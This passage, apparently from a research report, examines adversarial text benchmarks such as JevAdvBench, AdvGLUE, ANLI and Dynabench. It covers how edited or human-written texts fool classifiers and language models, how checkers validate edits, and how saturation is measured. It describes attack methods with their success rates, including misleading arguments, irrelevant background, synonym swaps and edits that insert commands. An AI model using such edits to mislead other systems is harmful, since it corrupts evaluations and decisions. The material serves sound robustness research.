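3. If the strict review finds that the answer has changed, the variant goes to GPT-6.1, a model from a different company, and drops out only if GPT-6.1 agrees. The second and third stages together removed 1,191 variants.

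That left 5,586. The share kept and the effect on Jev's results varied widely by method:

| Edit | Variants kept | Attack success before review | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of a sentence | 93% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Changed characters | 73% | 41.2% | 24.1% |
| Synonyms | 69% | 27.5% | 9.1% |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 69% | 79.6% | 77.2% |
| Someone's opinion about the answer | 67% | 63.5% | 57.5% |
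| Irrelevant background | 43% | 75.9% | 67.4% |
| Additional, nearly correct options | 19% | 38.4% | 8.3% |
| All twelve methods | 72% | 55.1% | 46.3% |

(The last row also includes the two kinds of reordering and three methods that insert commands.)

Background meant to be irrelevant was often relevant, and many of the options meant to be nearly correct were in fact correct. Without a review, adding options would have looked more than four times as effective as it was. The review cut the success rate for synonyms by two-thirds, so the old problem with word substitution persists even when a modern language model picks the words. One synonym edit that survived the review turns "How many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?" into "In what manner many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?" The new wording is barely grammatical, but the customer still clearly wants to know the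 limit.

Hu and colleagues strictly review only the variants that fool a model, because an invalid variant inflates the success rate only if it fools one. This biases the success rate downwards, because invalid variants that fool no model are counted as successful defences even though the model has kept an answer that is no longer correct. Suppose that 50 of 100 variants fool a model, and that ten of those 50 and ten of the other 50 are invalid. Reviewing all of them equally would leave 40 successes among 80 variants, or 50%. Reviewing only the successes leaves 40 among 90, or 44%.

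The bias is probably smaller for Jev than in this example, because the strict review covered variants that had fooled any of the twelve tested models, which must have included many that Jev resisted. The third stage also adds an opposite bias, since an invalid variant stays in whenever GPT-6.1 fails to confirm the verdict. Hu and colleagues also give a figure of 32.3%, which counts every removed variant as a failed attack. This may underestimate the attacker, who could have kept searching for a valid edit.

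They also measured how often Jev's answers change by chance. When they repeated the unedited questions, only 4 of 2,388 answers (0.17%) were wrong. This rate is low partly because they had already excluded questions that Jev got wrong in either of two earlier calls. An attack counts as successful only if at least two of three answers are wrong, so randomness can explain almost none of the 46.3%. But the repeat runs don't account for wrong labels, which are a much larger source of uncertainty here.

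Hu and colleagues checked the reviewers' verdicts only against 52 labels from another model, Claude Opus 5.5. The first review agreed with Claude on 75% of the variants, for a kappa of 0.14, and the strict review agreed on 74%, for a kappa of 0.41. The first kappa is low because two reviewers who gave each verdict at the same rates, but at random, would have agreed about 71% of the time. It may understate the quality of the review, because the sample contained only successful attacks that had already passed it, and these are the hard cases. But Hu and colleagues also used the 52 labels to adjust the strict prompt, so the kappa of 0.41 may be too high. Without human verdicts on the edited questions, it is hard to say how many of the 5,586 variants have the wrong answer in the key.

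### When the checker has the same weakness

An edit that fools the tested model may also fool the checker. For example, if respelling an insult makes a toxicity detector miss it, the checker may also classify it as non-toxic and remove it. The benchmark then loses a valid example that the detector would have got wrong.

If the checker's mistakes had nothing to do with the tested model's, they would shrink the benchmark without affecting anyone's score. The trouble starts when the two overlap. Suppose a detector misses 30% of valid examples. The checker wrongly rejects 60% of those, but only 10% of the examples that the detector gets right. The detector's measured miss rate is then

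$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.40}{0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.70 \times 0.90} = 16\%,$$

about half the true figure. TaeBench could have had a problem of this size. A detector that made exactly the same mistakes as its label filter would have missed about 29% of the toxic texts before the last step and none of them afterwards.

A checker that misses an invalid edit also distorts the comparison, because it favours models that miss the same edit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern in ordinary tests where one language model grades others. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given, and underrated more accurate ones. A benchmark checked by one model may therefore be least reliable for models that are better than the checker.

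JevAdvBench has a related problem before any attack begins. For 586 of its 862 questions, the reference answer is the one Jev gave consistently over ten runs. If Jev is consistently wrong about a question, the reference answer may be wrong too, and an attack that moves Jev to the right answer would count as a success.

### Other providers, blind labels and human audits

One remedy is to use a checker from a different company, as Hu and colleagues did with GPT-6.1. This helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on sentence pairs from MNLI, SNLI and a third dataset, with 100 human labels per item. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so the nine votes were worth about as much as two independent ones, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member. For judges whose errors have an average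 correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula puts the number of effective votes at

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

If the correlation $\rho$ is about 0.44, nine votes are equivalent to two independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.3, so adding more models of the same kind would help very little.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that typed decision models and language models also make correlated errors. When both graded texts against written criteria, the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high effort. The pattern was similar for a decision model from another vendor. Some of these "errors" may be cases on which the human raters disagreed. Still, JevAdvBench uses language models to check edits that fooled decision models, and the language models may make the same mistakes.

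Another remedy is blind labelling, in which the checker labels a text without knowing the reference answer or other models' answers, so it can't just go along with them. Three language-model agents labelled JevAdvBench's unedited questions this way and disagreed with 7 of the 591 answers that originally came from Jev. Five of those seven answers proved wrong. The true number of wrong answers is probably higher, because the check can't find mistakes that the agents share with Jev.

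I think blind labelling is the weaker choice for edited texts. A checker that gets only the edited text has the same task as the tested model and can be fooled by the same trick. A checker that also gets the original and the exact edit has an easier task. For example, one attack added to the question about virtual cards an argument that the number of cards depends on the account balance, "so the direct answer is the account balance". Jev accepted this with a confidence of at least 0.96. A reviewer who knows that this passage is the edit, and that the answer used to be the card limit, has good reason to doubt it. But the same reviewer may also approve edits that did change the answer. A benchmark maker could use both methods and send the texts on which they disagree to people.

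On ordinary texts, language models now agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and a language model judged whether 90 chatbot responses broke a given rule. The model agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), compared with 88.9% (kappa 0.76) among the annotators themselves. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies and found that language models agreed with people more than crowd workers did. The models tended to disagree with people on the same texts that people disagreed about among themselves.

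Neither result shows whether language models can reliably check texts edited to mislead a model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that model judges that do well on ordinary material can perform near chance on adversarial material. A benchmark maker who wants to rely on a model's verdicts should therefore measure its agreement with people on adversarial texts.

This is where human audits come in, and they are the most convincing remedy because they don't depend on models having different weaknesses. People label a random sample, and the maker uses it to estimate how often the checker is wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into the final estimate instead of treating the judge's verdicts as the truth. In the simplest form of this correction, if a checker accepts a share $t$ of valid examples, a share $p$ of invalid ones, and a share $A$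 of all examples, the true share of valid examples is

$$\frac{A-p}{t-p}.$$

The human samples for TaeBench imply that its label filter accepted 70.5% of toxic texts and 31.9% of non-toxic ones. If it accepted 65.9% of a new batch of similar texts, the formula would give a toxic share of 88%. Using the acceptance rate itself as the toxic share would underestimate it by 22 points.

If the checker shares a weakness with the tested model, it may be much less reliable on examples that fool that model, so the maker needs separate error rates for examples that fool the model and examples that don't. The sample should also include rejected examples. Zhu and colleagues had people label texts from before and after each filter, which is enough to estimate how many good examples the filter removed but not to show what those examples had in common.

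A human audit could estimate TaeBench's toxic share to within one percentage point, instead of three, if people labeled about 2,100 texts instead of 200. With five votes per text, this would take about 35 hours, compared with nearly 8,000 hours for the whole set.

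## What happens when people write the adversarial examples, round after round?

For AdvGLUE and TaeBench, software did most of the editing and people checked the results. People can also write the adversarial examples themselves. A writer composes a text, sees how a model classifies it, and keeps trying until the model makes a mistake. This is slower than running TextFooler, but writers can use wordplay, arithmetic or general knowledge instead of only swapping words. Once the organisers have enough texts, they retrain the model on them, and the writers attack the new version.

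### One round, step by step

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, set out a procedure that later projects adapted. Their dataset, ANLI, is one of AdvGLUE's sources. The task is natural language inference (NLI), as in MNLI, but with a passage in place of the first sentence. Given the passage, a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A round goes as follows:

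1. A writer gets a passage and a target label, and writes a statement that has this label.
2. The model classifies the statement, and the writer sees its probability for each label. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
3. If the model is wrong, the writer explains why it might have erred, and two other people label the statement. If they disagree with each other, a third person breaks the tie. The writer earns a bonus if the others confirm the label.
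4. The organisers reserve some of the confirmed errors for a test set. They train a new model on the remaining texts, including those that the old model got right, and begin the next round.

In one example, the passage was a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby field and left while the crowd chanted its name. The writer needed a statement that was definitely correct and wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, but the model labeled the statement "neither".

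The verification rule is fairly lenient. If only half of readers would give a statement the writer's label, it has a 50% chance of passing, compared with 19% under AdvGLUE's four-of-five rule. Still, a linguist who reviewed 500 development examples per round found ambiguous or debatable labels in only 3–4% of them.

### The three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In the first round, writers attacked a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI, using passages from Wikipedia. In the second, they attacked RoBERTa, whose training data also included the fact-checking dataset FEVER and the examples from round 1. For the third, Nie and colleagues added the round 2 examples to RoBERTa's training data and took passages from news, fiction, transcripts and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia. In rounds 2 and 3, each attempt went to one of several RoBERTa models that differed only in their random seeds, so that writers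 couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, retrained |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Model error confirmed by others | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average attempts per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
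| Average time per confirmed example | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s |

The small rise in round 3 probably came from the new kinds of passages, since the confirmed error rate on Wikipedia passages alone fell to 6.9%.

Checking labels became more important as the models improved. Confirmed model errors fell by more than half after round 1, but unconfirmed ones fell only from 11.4% to 8.5% in round 2, then rose to 8.9% in round 3. Because writers' mistakes fell less than the model's, about half of the apparent model errors in rounds 2 and 3 were unconfirmed.

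The first test scores were low. Random guessing would give 33%:

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MNLI (attacked in round 1) | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa: also FEVER, round 1 (attacked in round 2) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa: also round 2 (attacked in round 3) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 91.0 |
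| RoBERTa: everything | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| XLNet: everything | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| BERT: everything | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |

(These scores are from 2019, and current models do far better.)

BERT scores zero in round 1 by construction, because that test set contains only examples it got wrong. RoBERTa's scores in rounds 2 and 3 are low partly for a similar reason, because writers attacked RoBERTa in those rounds. With the same training data, RoBERTa beats BERT by four points on ordinary MNLI pairs but scores lower than BERT in both rounds. XLNet, a model of similar age that nobody attacked, also overtakes RoBERTa in those rounds.

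Surprisingly, a version of RoBERTa given the statements without the passages scored 46.3% in round 2 and 42.8% in round 3, only about two points lower than with the passages. Nie and colleagues argue that the tests were very hard, because training on ANLI alone gave a respectable 86% on MNLI. But a model without the passage should score 33%, so the writers' phrasing must have revealed some of the labels.

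Writers also changed their methods between rounds. Numerical reasoning, mostly about dates and ages, appeared in 38% of the round 1 examples that the linguist analysed but in less than a fifth of those from round 3. One would expect this drop if retraining works. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) argues that a model trained on the round 1 texts should get better at numbers, which pushes writers towards other weaknesses. However, the news stories and fiction in round 3 may also have contained fewer dates than Wikipedia.

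### Dynabench

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into an open-source web platform. It started with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. The last two are the closest to ordinary text classification.

For the first round of the sentiment dataset *DynaSent*, Potts, Geiger and colleagues (2020) took sentences from existing reviews instead of asking people to write them. They trained a RoBERTa model on five review datasets and used it to search millions of Yelp reviews for difficult sentences. In half of their sample, the model had classified a sentence from a one-star review as positive or one from a five-star review as negative. Five people then labelled each sentence as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. In the second round, workers on Dynabench tried to fool a new model that had also been trained on the first round's sentences.

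Writers tend to find one trick and repeat it. Many found they could fool the model by attributing an opinion to someone else and denying it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". A model can learn this pattern without getting any better at classifying sentiment. Potts and colleagues therefore gave writers a sentence from a real review to edit, which produced longer sentences with a more varied vocabulary. They used only these edited sentences in the second round's test set.

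For hate speech, *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) used 20 hired and trained annotators instead of anonymous crowd workers. Over four rounds, the annotators produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. The first model they tried to fool had been trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 existing datasets. After round 1, half of the entries were minimal edits meant to reverse the label, such as changing the target of an attack from a minority to the local council. A model can learn from these edits where the boundary between hateful and non-hateful text lies, but they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the correct label changes.

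In all three datasets, the models became harder to fool:

| Model error rate | ANLI | DynaSent | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 18.3% | 47% (found sentences) | 54.7% |
| Round 2 | 8.1% | 19% | 34.3% |
| Round 3 | 8.6% | – | 27.8% |
| Round 4 | – | – | 27.7% |

The columns are not comparable because the tasks, writers and ways of counting differ. Kiela and colleagues report a confirmed error rate of 33% for the NLI task, although all but about 1,000 of its examples came from ANLI, where the rate was 9.5%. Perhaps the lower figure counts every attempt and the higher one only the examples that stayed in the dataset. DynaSent's second round had both a better model and a different source of sentences, so the drop from 47% to 19% cannot be attributed to the model alone. Some workers misunderstood the task, and many wrote sentences with mixed sentiment, a label the model could not give.

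Potts and colleagues chose DynaSent's test sentences so that the attacked model would score 33%, the same as chance. They estimate human performance at 88% for the first round and 90% for the second, and call these estimates conservative. But they scored the same five people who had set the labels, and at least four of them had to agree on every test sentence, so the figures are inflated in the same way as AdvGLUE's "human accuracy".

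Facebook's researchers later extended Dynabench. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service that runs uploaded models and measures their accuracy, speed, memory use and robustness, and *Dynatask* (2022) let other researchers create their own tasks. Dynabench then moved from Facebook to MLCommons, the association behind the MLPerf hardware benchmarks, which formed a working group to develop it. Facebook Research's *dynabench* code repository now directs contributors there.

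### Are people better attackers than software?

ANLI's writers could write whatever they liked, so their success rates are a poor guide to how people compare with TextFooler. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compares people with automatic attacks under similar limits. In the study, 43 people were asked to fool a RoBERTa sentiment classifier by replacing single words in IMDB reviews, without adding or deleting any, while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. After each change, participants saw the classifier's new prediction, and colours showed which words mattered most to it. The researchers then ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews and had other people rate the sentiment of the results.

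| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Successful edits that kept the sentiment | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

(The last column covers only successful edits that kept the sentiment.)

Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough rate of valid attacks, which is about 28% for people, 33% for Genetic, 35% for BAE and 92% for TextFooler. People did worst, even though they had instructions to preserve the meaning. The limits made the task hard, since people fooled the classifier 86% of the time when they could replace words without regard to meaning or grammar.

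Their 58% is close to the rate at which other people confirmed writers' successes in ANLI, which suggests that people trying to fool a model are poor judges of whether they have kept the label. TextFooler's 93% looks too high next to the 41% that Asthana and colleagues found on IMDB. The scoring rules account for some of the gap, because Mozes and colleagues left out texts with an average rating of exactly 3 instead of counting them as lost labels. Long reviews also help preserve the label. In one of them, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", but raters still found the review very negative, presumably because of everything else in it.

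Mozes and colleagues emphasise how few queries people needed. But the figure of 10.9 understates the number because it leaves out the queries used to colour the words, whereas TextFooler's 515 queries include the ones it uses to rank words. People also could not have made thousands of attempts, and Mozes and colleagues suggest testing the automatic attacks with an equally small number of queries. People were also slow, taking an average of 111 minutes for four reviews, or nearly half an hour each.

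So a benchmark maker has little reason to hire writers for word swaps. Writers are useful for the kinds of text that attack software doesn't produce, like the statement about the goose.

### Do more rounds help?

The early evidence was mixed. In ANLI, training on one round's examples mainly helped models with examples from that same round. BERT is the best test of this because people stopped writing examples against it after round 1. Training on the first two rounds raised its score on round 3 only from 28.8% to 33.4%, which is chance level. Adding round 3's own training data raised it to 46.1%.

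The hate speech models improved a great deal at first and then levelled off. On the round 4 test set, the F1 score, averaged over the two labels, was 60.9 for the round 2 model, 74.8 for the round 3 model and 76.0 for the round 4 model. Vidgen and colleagues note that their annotators became more skilled, so a constant error rate of about 28% could hide some progress, but the test scores suggest little progress between the last two models. The models also improved on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test cases, from 60% in the first round to 95% in the last. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in round 2 the annotators received a list of known weaknesses that overlaps with what HateCheck tests.

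Three or four rounds may be too few to judge. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds by keeping the problem very small, with only ten passages from old books and two labels. Three groups of crowd workers wrote 550 statements per round. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and one tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. Researchers wrote the test set of 1,000 statements about the same passages, without any model to fool.

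For the first four rounds, the statements written without a model were the best training data. By round 20, the order had reversed. RoBERTa scored 84.4% after training on the third group's texts. It made 26% fewer errors than after training on the first group's texts, which implies a score of about 79% with those. People scored 93.2%.

| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
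| Statements left after label checks | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Accuracy from the statement alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| ALBERT's test score after training | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

ALBERT, in the last row, played no part in collecting the adversarial texts, but it still gained 2.7 points from them, about half of RoBERTa's gain. So perhaps half of the benefit was specific to the kind of model the writers had attacked, and the rest carried over to ALBERT.

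The benefit didn't extend to two outside NLI test sets, where all three versions of RoBERTa did about as well as the model had before any of this training. Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, although Wallace and colleagues argue that the better results justify the expense. Their experiment is stronger evidence that many rounds help a model master a narrow domain, such as one company's support requests, than that they make it robust in general.

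### What selecting for errors leaves out

These training sets included texts that the model got right. The test sets of ANLI and DynaSent are more selective, and ANLI's contain only texts that the attacked models got wrong. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to this practice on two grounds.

One is coverage. If the attacked model handles negation well, few examples with negation get into the test, and a later model that handles it badly loses almost nothing. The other is that a model can do well by being different instead of better. Suppose model A gets 100 of 1,000 ordinary examples wrong, and those 100 become the test. Model B gets 150 of the 1,000 wrong, but only 30 of them are among A's errors. An improved version of A fixes half of its old errors and makes no new ones:

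| | Errors on all 1,000 | Score on the test of A's errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0% |
| A, improved | 50 | 50% |
| B | 150 | 70% |

B wins the test even though it makes three times as many errors as the improved A. The numbers are made up, but RoBERTa's scores below BERT's in ANLI show the same effect on a smaller scale. The title of *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) refers to this problem.

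A test built from the errors of one generation of models may not stay hard for the next, either. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) gives the example of SWAG, a dataset that fooled most models when it came out in 2018 but that BERT soon solved.

Kiela and colleagues concede much of this. On how a benchmark can account for models that don't exist yet, they write, "Obviously, we can't". But they argue that the worst case matters more than the average when real people use a model, and that the distortions are manageable. They recommend testing models on every past round and on good ordinary test sets, not just on the latest round. They also suggest that writers attack several models with different designs at once, so that the test depends less on any one model's quirks.

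The first recommendation largely answers the objection about coverage, if people report the ordinary scores alongside the adversarial ones. The second is a weaker answer to the objection that models gain an advantage by differing from the ones attacked. ANLI's writers attacked several models in rounds 2 and 3, but all were RoBERTa models, and RoBERTa still scored lower. Dynabench's fourth NLI round used two different designs, which should help, but a model unlike either would still have an advantage.

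The findings on diversity give defenders of adversarial data collection only a little support. Bowman and Dahl worried that selecting for errors would make datasets less varied. Wallace and colleagues compared statements written against a retrained model, against a fixed model, and without a model. Those written against the retrained model were the most varied, but those written against the fixed model were slightly less varied than those written without one. The training sets also kept texts that had failed to fool the model, so the result doesn't show that a test set made only of texts that fooled the model would be equally varied.

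Bowman and Dahl would rather have larger ordinary tests with more reliable labels, but those are expensive too. Tests need more examples as models approach the ceiling, because telling 98% accuracy from 98.1% takes far more examples than telling 80% from 81%. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. Kiela and colleagues put ANLI's cost at about $1 per example, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. They hope adversarial tests will last long enough to justify the extra cost.

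Both sides accept using human attackers to compare models. Bowman and Dahl accept competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid adversarial examples for each of several models, and Kiela and colleagues already treat the rate at which people fool a model as a measure of its quality. Like a live attack by software, such a contest treats models evenly because each one faces examples written to fool it. But the writers also have to be equally good against each model, and Vidgen and colleagues' annotators improved with practice. The organisers would need the same people to attack all the models in a random order, and would have to pay them again whenever a new model came out.

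## When is an adversarial benchmark saturated, and which ones are?

An adversarial benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. Researchers have used the word loosely, to mean either high scores or scores above a human baseline. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition and applies it to 60 language model benchmarks, including Adversarial NLI.

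### Saturation, stagnation and human level

By their definition, a benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are also near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are just as close but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated. Reaching human level is a separate matter. Suppose that people get 90% right on each of three tests with a few thousand texts:

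| Scores of the five best models | State of the test |
|---|---|
| 97.0–97.4% | saturated |
| 60.0–60.4% | stagnated |
| 91–97% | above human level, but still separates the models |

A stagnated test may become useful again when a new kind of model solves the examples that all the current ones get wrong. A saturated test has few such examples left, apart from those with wrong labels. (Wrong labels lower the ceiling, so a test with 6% of them saturates at about 94%.)

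Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition of saturation because many benchmarks have none and others measure them inconsistently. For example, annotators who flipped coins would score 83% on AdvGLUE's "human accuracy".

Saturation can be good news, since models that saturate a valid benchmark have mastered its task. For an adversarial benchmark, that would mean models now resist its attacks, though perhaps only because developers tuned their defences to those attacks.

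*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) uses a simpler rule, calling a dataset saturated once more than half of the models tested exceed 80% accuracy. The paper tests 41 small language models on recognising what a user wants, such as setting an alarm. SNIPS, which has only seven possible intents, is saturated under this rule, with 32 of the 41 models above 80%. BLOOM-7B scored 91.4% on SNIPS but averaged only about 21% over the whole suite.

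The rule is easy to apply, but the result depends on which models the testers include. If they had added 23 more weak models, SNIPS would no longer have counted as saturated. The rule also ignores how close the best models are to each other. On MASSIVE, a dataset of requests to voice assistants, no model reached 80%, so it counts as unsaturated. Yet Ganesh and colleagues could not statistically separate the top five models on it, so by the stricter definition it has stagnated for this group of models.

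### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn their definition into a number between 0 and 1. Let $s_1$ be the best model's score, $s_5$ the fifth-best model's, and $n$ the number of test examples. They divide the gap between the two scores by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{m}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad m = \sqrt{n}.$$

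If the five models have the same score, $R$ is 0 and the index $S$ is 1. As the gap grows relative to chance, $S$ falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "low" between 0.01 and 0.3, "high" from 0.7, and "very high" from 0.9.

The ordinary formula for a standard error has $n$ where this one has $m = \sqrt{n}$. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen examples to hundreds of thousands, and with the full $n$ the largest ones would seem unsaturated almost regardless of their scores.

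This choice can decide the result. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on 1,420 texts, the size of AdvGLUE's sentiment test:

| Sample size in the formula | Standard error of the gap | $R$ | $S$ | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{1420} \approx 38$ | 6.6 points | 0.30 | 0.91 | very high |
| 1,420 | 1.1 points | 1.86 | 0.03 | low |

The same scores land near opposite ends of the scale. Using a number below 1,420 is somewhat justified, because AdvGLUE contains several edits of the same sentence and a model that misreads one edit is likely to misread another. But that can't justify treating 1,420 texts as 38, which is roughly the square root. Using the square root also means that halving the standard error takes 16 times as many texts, instead of the usual four times.

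The reduced sample size also seems to conflict with the definition. Akhtar and colleagues consider two models statistically alike if $R$ is at most 1.96, the usual threshold for 95% confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the top five models were 11.4 points apart, which gives an $R$ of 1.23 and an index of 0.22. An index that low classes the benchmark as useful, even though an $R$ below 1.96 implies that its top models are indistinguishable. With the full sample size, $R$ would be about 8.7.

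When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full sample size to check how much the choice matters, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 11 (18.3%) stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

The index also doesn't account for the highest possible score. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top five models scored 98.2–99.2%, and the index is 0.92. On LiveBench, which its makers update regularly, the top five were about as close together but at around 79%, and the index is higher, at 0.99, even though there is more room for improvement. Five models that guessed on a two-label test and scored 50–51% would also get 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues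 recognise this and describe LiveBench as stagnated, but a reader has to look at the scores to tell that the models are still well below the ceiling.

### Why a paired test separates models better

Both models classify the same texts, some of which are hard for every model, but the formula for $R$ treats the models as if each had been scored on a different random sample. A paired test removes this shared difficulty by counting only the texts that exactly one model classifies correctly.

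Take the models with 92% and 90% again and call them A and B. Their answers might divide like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 1,262 | 44 |
| **A wrong** | 16 | 98 |

The 1,360 texts on which both are right or both are wrong say nothing about which model is better. On the other 60, A wins 44 to 16. If the models were equally good, each would win about half. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

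$$z = \frac{44 - 16}{\sqrt{44 + 16}} = 3.6.$$

A split this uneven would occur by chance about three times in 10,000, whereas the unpaired calculation gave 1.86, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The paired test gives a stronger result because the models share 98 errors. If their errors were independent, they would share only about 11 and disagree on about 233 texts, and McNemar's test would also give 1.86. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so a paired test usually helps. Here the difference would be significant as long as the models disagreed on no more than 204 texts.

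Even a paired test needs enough texts to detect a difference between models. Ganesh and colleagues used McNemar's test on 500 MASSIVE requests, and none of the ten comparisons among the top five models was significant (p-values from 0.14 to 0.34).

The test also requires each model's answer to every text, so nobody can run it on the totals that leaderboards publish, which is a good reason for benchmark makers to release individual answers. Fixed test sets suit paired tests well. With a live attack, a tester can still pair the results by original text and count the originals on which only one model withstood the attack.

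### How common saturation is

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Using the full sample size can only lower the index, so with the same scores and cut-offs, at most 29 benchmarks would be rated high or very high, and possibly far fewer.

Akhtar and colleagues then looked for properties that are associated with saturation. When they considered all the properties together, age and test set size had the most consistent effects. By itself, age had a modest effect that was not statistically significant. Among benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old.

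The effect of size is partly built into the index. If a benchmark with 500 examples has an index of 0.90, expanding it to 50,000 examples with the same scores lowers the index to 0.35. Larger tests do measure small differences more precisely, so their advantage is real, but the regression was bound to show some of it because of how the index is calculated.

Akhtar and colleagues found no apparent benefit from hiding test data and conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation, but they had only four private benchmarks to compare with 56 public ones. Even if hiding the data halved the risk of saturation, from 48% to 24%, two or more of the four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so the benefit would be easy to miss. The comparison is weak evidence against private test sets, and it doesn't address their other purpose, keeping answers out of training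 data.

Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, have kept separating models for years. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older on average. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that adversarial design may also reduce saturation, but their evidence is thin because they did not compare adversarial benchmarks with ordinary ones as groups. They also found that the 40 benchmarks with known defects, such as wrong labels or leaked answers, were more saturated than the other 20. But those 40 were nearly two years older on average, so people have had more time to find their defects.

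### AdvGLUE since 2021

AdvGLUE is not among the 60, so its saturation has to be judged from its scores. On its leaderboard, which uses the hidden test set, DeBERTa led in August 2021 with 60.86. CreAT reached 62.49 in March 2022, and the last entry, an unnamed model from the Chinese institute CASIA, reached 65.45 that July. Developers had moved on to prompted language models, and GPT-4's 78% in 2023 was reported in a paper rather than on the leaderboard.

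The most recent scores for a wide range of models come from Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, a platform that has tested more than 120 language models for safety, security and privacy. They prompted the models without training them for the tasks. They list 20 models' results on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, including these:

| Model | AdvGLUE, five tasks | AdvGLUE, sentiment only | AdvGLUE++, five tasks |
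|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 85.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 79.1% | 67.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.2% | 79.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.2% | 72.3% | 64.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.0% | 79.1% | 58.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1% | 67.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 66.2% | 54.1% |

(The five-task figures are averages of the separate task scores. Deniz and colleagues label some of these models just "GPT-5", "Gemini 3" or "Claude-4.5", but an appendix identifies them as the smaller versions named here.)

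The companies' models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and most are the cheaper versions of their generation. AdvGLUE scores don't seem to be available for the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably score higher.

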